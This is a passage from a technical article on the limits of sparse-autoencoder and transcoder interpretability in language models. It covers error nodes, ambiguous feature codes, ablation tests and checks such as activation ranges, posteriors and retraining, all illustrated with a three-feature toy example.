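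Without the error vectors, the errors compound. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and no correction, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the model was very confident. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses 32 transcoders to trace circuits in an image generator. It notes that small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement, so it also compares whole images produced with and without the transcoders.

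Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs' errors account for 1–15% of the variance, though their own table implies 17% for one attention layer. They measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when they set everything outside the circuit to its average value. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with every node at its average. On subject–verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. But the smaller circuits included nodes for the SAEs' errors, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit they interpret in most detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

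The evidence suggests that an error node contains more than noise, which makes it matter more. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of x could predict about half of the error vector (15–72% across SAEs). They infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Both the predictable part of the error and the rest increased the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

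Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about how harmful these errors are. Gurnee found that replacing x with its SAE reconstruction increased the loss more than a random change of the same length did. Two later studies found that this excess disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activation vectors. So SAE errors affect the model as much as real differences between texts do. They may not be unusually harmful, but an analyst can't dismiss them as noise.

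Error nodes sometimes hide the parts of a circuit that researchers most want to explain. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see features for refusal at the end of the prompt but couldn't trace what had activated them.

### When ablation can't choose between circuits

Suppose two analysts explain the same output at x = (1, 1). One uses the code (0, 0, 1) and a circuit that runs through "recipe". The other uses the code (1, 1, 0) and a circuit that runs through "French" and "legal". Each tests their circuit by removing its active features. The first analyst subtracts d₃ and the second subtracts d₁ + d₂, which is the same vector. Both circuits pass the test because x moves to (0, 0) and the output falls by 1.5, as predicted, in each case.

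Partial ablations of x give more detail, but they can't show whether French was present in the text. Subtracting d₁ alone moves x to (0, 1) and lowers the output by 1, whether the text is a French statute or a recipe. This shows that the later layers can respond to the French direction separately. If the output had a threshold, partial ablations could also show whether reaching it requires both directions at once.

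A partial ablation one layer earlier can distinguish the circuits. If the analyst removes the "French spelling" feature from the French statute, x becomes (0, 1) and the output falls to 0.5, as the French-and-legal circuit predicts. In the recipe circuit, feature 3's encoder score falls to max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. Feature 3 is the only node that leads to the output, so this circuit wrongly predicts an output of 0.

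This test works only if the analyst compares the sizes of the effects. The output should fall under both circuits, so the direction of the change alone can't distinguish them. The test also assumes that the earlier feature's activation is right. An analyst who doubts this can change the text instead, for example by translating the statute into English, which should also leave x at (0, 1).

Inputs on which only one feature occurs test whether the features are real. Plain French text should give x = (1, 0) and an output of 1, an English statute (0, 1) and 0.5, and an English recipe (1, 1) and 1.5. If English recipes never gave (1, 1), feature 3 might be just a composite of the other two, and its label would be wrong. In the example, all three features are real and would pass, so these inputs would not break the tie.

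### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. If this works, errors in the feature activations waste some effort on false leads but don't change the conclusions.

There is good evidence that the hypotheses are better than guesses. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. Influence also predicted how ablating a feature would affect the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

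However, some of the intervention tests can hardly fail. The graph predicts that removing feature s will lower t's encoder score by z_s·w_st. The experiment subtracts z_s times the vectors that s writes, which lowers the score by the same amount when attention is frozen. As with the gradient predictions for single features, the inferred activation appears in both the prediction and the result, so a false node would pass too. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. The informative tests measure later effects, where s changes t and t in turn changes something else.

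They describe their tests of these later effects as very coarse. They usually change a whole supernode, check the direction of the effect, and report the layer range that gives the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output noticeably. Interventions like these could confirm both the recipe circuit and the French-and-legal one.

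Ameisen and colleagues tested more exactly how far the graphs can be trusted by making the same change in the original model and in the one built for the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. One reason may be that the graph's model keeps its error vectors fixed, while Li's experiments on Pythia-70M show that the real errors can change after an intervention.

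Interventions also can't test a node that the graph leaves out. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer and C from B at the next. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with a single feature that detects A and writes both B and C, and a sparsity penalty favours this because it uses one active feature instead of two. The LessWrong forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates such shortcuts in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The shortened circuits matched the model's behaviour but hid its intermediate steps, and the post gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, where the per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven links that the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features at the first layer.

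A stricter experiment would compare each intervention with a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses random sets with the same number of features at each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups. If these sets had as much effect as the labelled features, the labels would not explain the effect. This control helps rule out effects that any features would have, but it would not resolve the tie at (1, 1), because both circuits would have a larger effect than the random sets there.

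Marks and colleagues ran a practical test that doesn't require every activation to be right. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession and ablated them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Using gender labels to help choose 55 features did no better for profession. Their judgments about the features were therefore good enough to remove most of an unwanted dependence across many biographies, even if some of those features were active or inactive on the wrong inputs.

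## How can an analyst measure the ambiguity and test a claim against it?

Barez and colleagues recommend that SAE studies report how many features never fire, how many are duplicates and how many recur between training runs, as well as the reconstruction error. The three-feature dictionary would pass all of these checks, even though an encoder that returns "recipe" at x = (1, 1) is wrong on 60% of those tokens. Every feature fires, no two columns are closer than 45 degrees, two well-trained encoders would probably return the same codes, and the reconstruction error is zero. Other checks can find this kind of error. The compute they need ranges from a few inner products to retraining the SAE or the network itself.

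### Near-ties and replaceable features

An analyst can first check the margin by which the encoder selected a feature. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 256 active features on a small language model. In one SAE, the median gap between the 256th and 257th highest scores was 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the smallest amount of noise they added in other experiments. A claim that rests on one of the weakest active features is therefore fragile. A wide gap means only that the encoder would select the same feature for a slightly different x, whether or not that selection is correct.

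The analyst next looks for features that could replace one another. For a set S of features, let D_S contain only their columns, scaled to length 1. The matrix D_SᵀD_S lists the cosines between these columns. If its smallest eigenvalue is λ, some length-1 change to the code changes x by only √λ, and the corresponding eigenvector shows which features are involved. For all three features in the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 is (0.5, 0.5, −0.71). Adding it to the code raises features 1 and 2 and lowers feature 3 without changing x.

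The result depends on which features go into S. If the encoder returns feature 3 alone at (1, 1), then S = {3} has a single eigenvalue of 1, so there appears to be no ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues instead use the 2k features with the largest encoder outputs on a token. With k = 1, S would contain feature 3 and one other feature, and its smallest eigenvalue would be 0.29. This set still misses the exact exchange, which involves three features. In general, a set of 2k features can miss rival codes with more than k active features.

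The eigenvalues can also indicate ambiguity where there is none, because they don't account for the rule that activations can't be negative. At x = (1, 0), that rule leaves only one possible code.

For the standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' eigenvalue average was 0.183, well above the value for random columns. This average is the sum of a column's squared cosines with the other columns in S, averaged over the columns. Features active on the same token therefore overlap more than random columns do, with a typical cosine of about 0.05 instead of 0.036. The average can obscure the smallest eigenvalue on each token, but that eigenvalue is quick to compute because S has only 80 features.

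### Recomputing the code

An analyst can test whether a claim depends on the encoder by keeping the dictionary fixed and recomputing the code with matching pursuit or FISTA. This is far slower than running the encoder, but practical for a claim about a few hundred tokens. If the new code fits x at least as well and leaves out a feature the claim relies on, the claim needs other support.

Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence. At (1, 1), matching pursuit, FISTA and the encoder all select feature 3, which is wrong for every French legal text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recomputing activations can't repair a bad dictionary either.

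In a stricter test, the analyst removes feature j's column from the dictionary, solves for the code again and measures how much worse the fit becomes. Features 1 and 2 reconstruct (1, 1) exactly without feature 3, so x = (1, 1) is not evidence that feature 3 was on. Without feature 1, the best fit to x = (1, 0) leaves an error of 0.71, so if the dictionary is right, feature 1 must have been on.

### Finding the whole range

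Deleting a feature shows only whether its activation could be zero. To find the full range, the analyst looks for the smallest and largest values of z_j among codes that satisfy three conditions:

- No activation is negative.
- The reconstruction error ‖x − Dz‖ is at most a tolerance ε.
- The sum of the activations is at most a budget B.

At x = (1, 1) with ε = 0, the non-negative codes are (1 − t, 1 − t, t) with t between 0 and 1. The entries of each code sum to 2 − t, so a code is within the budget B only if t is at least 2 − B.

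| Budget | Range for features 1 and 2 | Range for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Below 1 | no code fits | no code fits |

A budget of 1.2, which is 20% above the smallest sum that fits x, makes the recipe feature look almost certain to be strongly on. This narrower range comes from the assumed budget rather than from the data. The budget excludes the true code for a French legal text, which is (1, 1, 0) and has a sum of 2.

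Reporting the budget at which a claim fails is therefore more informative. The claim that feature 3 was on holds for every budget below 2, which is twice the smallest possible sum, and readers can judge whether a code of that size is plausible. The budget also depends on how the columns are scaled. If d₃ had length one, the smallest sum would be 1.41, and no code would meet a budget of 1.2.

The analyst can test some claims without a budget. At x = (2, 1), feature 1's activation can range from 1 to 2, and feature 3's from 0 to 1. The analyst can therefore claim that feature 1 was on, though not how strongly, but can't claim that feature 3 was on, since its activation could be 0.

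Allowing for reconstruction error widens every range. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a budget of 1.2, feature 3's range at (1, 1) grows from 0.8–1 to 0.66–1.07. The tolerance has to be at least as large as the encoder's error, or it would exclude the encoder's code. For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, that error is typically about 0.4 for inputs of length one, so many ranges would probably be too wide to support a claim.

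Each range requires solving two convex optimisation problems, which standard software handles reliably, so the 40 active features on one token require 80. Limiting the number of active features, as TopK does, would make each problem combinatorial and much harder, so the budget on the sum serves as a substitute.

### Repeating the analysis on other codes

The same method can test a claim about several features at once. Suppose an analyst claims that the recipe feature contributed more than the French feature to the output x₁ + 0.5x₂. The difference between their attributions is 1.5z₃ − z₁. At (1, 1), this difference ranges from −1 to 1.5 without a budget, so the claim fails. With a budget of 1.2, it ranges from 1 to 1.5, so the claim holds. Calculating the difference directly is better than comparing the two features' separate ranges, because their activations can't vary independently.

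A circuit is too complicated to optimise in this way. The analyst can instead rebuild it from several codes, such as the encoder's, those from matching pursuit and FISTA, and those at the ends of the ranges. If any of them reverses the conclusion, x alone doesn't support it. If none does, the conclusion is more credible, but a code the analyst didn't try could still reverse it.

### Giving each code a probability

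A range treats all the permitted codes alike, whereas a posterior distribution gives each code a probability based on how well it fits x and how common the analyst assumed it to be beforehand (the prior).

Both on-or-off codes at (1, 1) fit perfectly, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. With the true rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04, the probability of a recipe is 40%. Raising the assumed rate of recipes from 0.04 to 0.1 raises that probability to 64%. If the analyst assumes the same rate p for every feature, the probability of a recipe is 1 − p. For an SAE with 40 active features out of 4,096, p would be about 0.01 and the probability of a recipe about 99%.

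An analyst can correct a bad prior using the whole corpus, but not using a single token. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) learn the prior rates along with the dictionary. Their method, BeFOND, treats each feature as on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that it is on, without using an encoder. If one feature already accounts for part of x, the probability that features with similar directions are on falls, which is called explaining away.

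Vafaii and colleagues also prove that an ordinary encoder's output can't simply be converted into a probability. Their proof covers encoders that compute each feature from one weighted sum of the entries of x, such as ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but not TopK. It assumes on-or-off features and Gaussian noise. If a feature's column is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other column, no function of that weighted sum gives the exact probability for every x.

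BeFOND's own probabilities can be misleading at a point like (1, 1), because it stores one probability per feature and treats the features as independent once x is known. The correct separate probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying them gives 22% for French and legal text and 6% for a recipe, which leaves 72% for codes that don't fit x. When there is little noise, the training objective heavily penalises codes that don't fit, so the best independent approximation gives almost all the probability to one code. Features 1 and 2 would then each have a probability near 100%, when the correct value is 60%. If BeFOND learned its prior from these probabilities, the rate for recipes would fall from 4% towards 1.44%, which would reinforce the mistake. Vafaii and colleagues plan to add dependencies between pairs of features.

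BeFOND performs well on standard tests. With about 524,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, single-feature probes were 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best encoder-based SAE trained on the same amount of data. BeFOND also scored higher at changing one attribute of the model's output without affecting others (0.827 compared with 0.748). It takes more compute because it repeats inference steps. These scores don't measure whether features with a probability of 0.7 are on 70% of the time.

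When activations are graded, an analyst also needs to distinguish whether a feature was on from how strongly it was on. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives each entry of the code a probability of being active and a separate distribution for its size. The paper acknowledges limited theoretical support for treating the result as the true posterior.

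Adding random noise to an encoder's scores is not a substitute for a posterior. Baker and Li tested SAEs that add noise before choosing the top 256 of 2,048 features. In one of them, two passes over the same token had a support overlap of only 0.109, compared with 0.067 for two random choices. About a quarter of the chosen features had a score of zero before the noise was added. The codes explained about 47% of the variance, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Samples from a posterior should be codes that could have produced x, and most of these could not. Baker and Li suggest adding the noise to the decision about whether a feature is on, or using a prior that gives zero a substantial probability. They tested only one small model.

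### Training a second SAE

Training a second SAE can show whether a feature's direction and activations depend on the training run, which no check on a single dictionary can show. It takes as much compute as training the first. If a matched feature is on in one SAE and off in the other for the same input, neither SAE alone is enough to support a claim that the feature was on.

However, comparing columns can exaggerate the disagreement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two TopK SAEs can reconstruct the same signal exactly with almost unrelated directions. Suppose x is always a multiple of a single direction v. One SAE can represent v with two columns that lean away from it on opposite sides, and another can do the same in a different plane. If each column has a cosine of 0.3 with v, the cosine between any column from one SAE and any column from the other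 can be no higher than 0.09. An analyst who matched columns would conclude that the two SAEs had nothing in common, although both represent v perfectly. Comparing what groups of features add to x would avoid this mistake.

Ablation would also be misleading here. Each of the two active features contributes a vector 1.67 times as long as x, and the parts of these vectors that don't point along v cancel. Removing one feature therefore causes an error larger than x.

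Agreement between the two SAEs can also be misleading, since both may share the same bias. An analyst can test the encoder alone by training a second encoder on the first SAE's frozen dictionary, which also takes less compute than training a second SAE.

### Training for less ambiguity

Researchers can also try to make the codes less ambiguous. On Pythia-160M, the iSAE penalty reduced Nelson and colleagues' eigenvalue measure from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random columns. The language model's loss when it ran on the reconstruction hardly changed (4.004 to 4.003). But only the codes from matching pursuit became more stable, so an analyst would have to use that slower method to benefit.

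Requiring every pair of columns to be nearly perpendicular gives a stronger guarantee but limits the size of the dictionary. The coherence condition guarantees unique codes with 40 active features only if the cosine between every two columns is below about 0.013. In 768 dimensions, no dictionary with more than about 875 columns can meet that limit.

A unique code can also be wrong. If the dictionary for the three-feature example had only the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), every x would have exactly one code. The code for (1, 1) would always be French and legal, so the analyst would misread every recipe.

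Changing the network as well as the dictionary could avoid this, because the network might learn to store recipes elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe how Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE while keeping the decoder columns close to perpendicular. They report that this gives activation vectors a unique feature representation.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the model around it. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction usually makes a model worse at predicting text, and their method removed 30–55% of this extra loss for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Later layers then compute from Dz, so the analyst knows exactly which code produced their input. But the encoder can still return "recipe" for a French legal text. The findings also describe the modified model rather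 than the original, so a developer relying on them has to use the modified model and accept the remaining loss.

### Testing the checks

Researchers can first try a check on artificial data, where they know the true codes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activation vectors from known directions, so an analyst can count how often a range contains the true activation. The benchmark adjusts its directions to be as close to perpendicular as possible, which may make the task easier than with a trained dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues made the task harder by reducing the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between directions.

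A useful test measures the error rate on the tokens where the check supports a claim, because a high overall success rate can hide frequent errors there. Suppose an analyst in the three-feature example always sets the budget 20% above the smallest sum that fits x. Feature 3's range then contains its true activation on 96% of tokens. The range excludes zero on 7.84% of tokens, and on those the analyst would claim to have found a recipe. Only 51% of those claims are correct.

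### Matching the check to the claim

In the table below, a population moment is a rate, average or covariance over many tokens, and the true code is the set of activations that produced x.

| Claim | What it depends on | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Adding d_j makes the model write about a topic | Direction | Compare with random directions of the same length, and with the matching column from a second SAE |
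| A concept occurs in 4% of tokens | Population moment | Label a random sample of text, or use covariances if the features are independent |
| A concept is more common in one corpus than in another | Population moment | Measure the encoder's sensitivity and specificity in both corpora |
| The encoder turned feature j on for this token | Encoder output | Run the encoder, and see how close the score was to the cutoff |
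| Texts where feature j fires get more clicks | Encoder output | Test the association on new texts |
| The concept was present on this token | True code | Read the text, or test the feature's label and check that its range excludes zero at every plausible budget |
| Feature j contributed 1.5 to this output | Direction and true code | Find the smallest and largest attribution among the codes that fit |
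| Removing the concept on this token would change the answer | Direction and true code | Repeat the ablation with other codes that fit, and remove the concept from the text |
| The model computed its answer through feature j | Directions and true codes at several layers | Rebuild the circuit from other codes, then ablate an earlier feature and compare the sizes of the effects |
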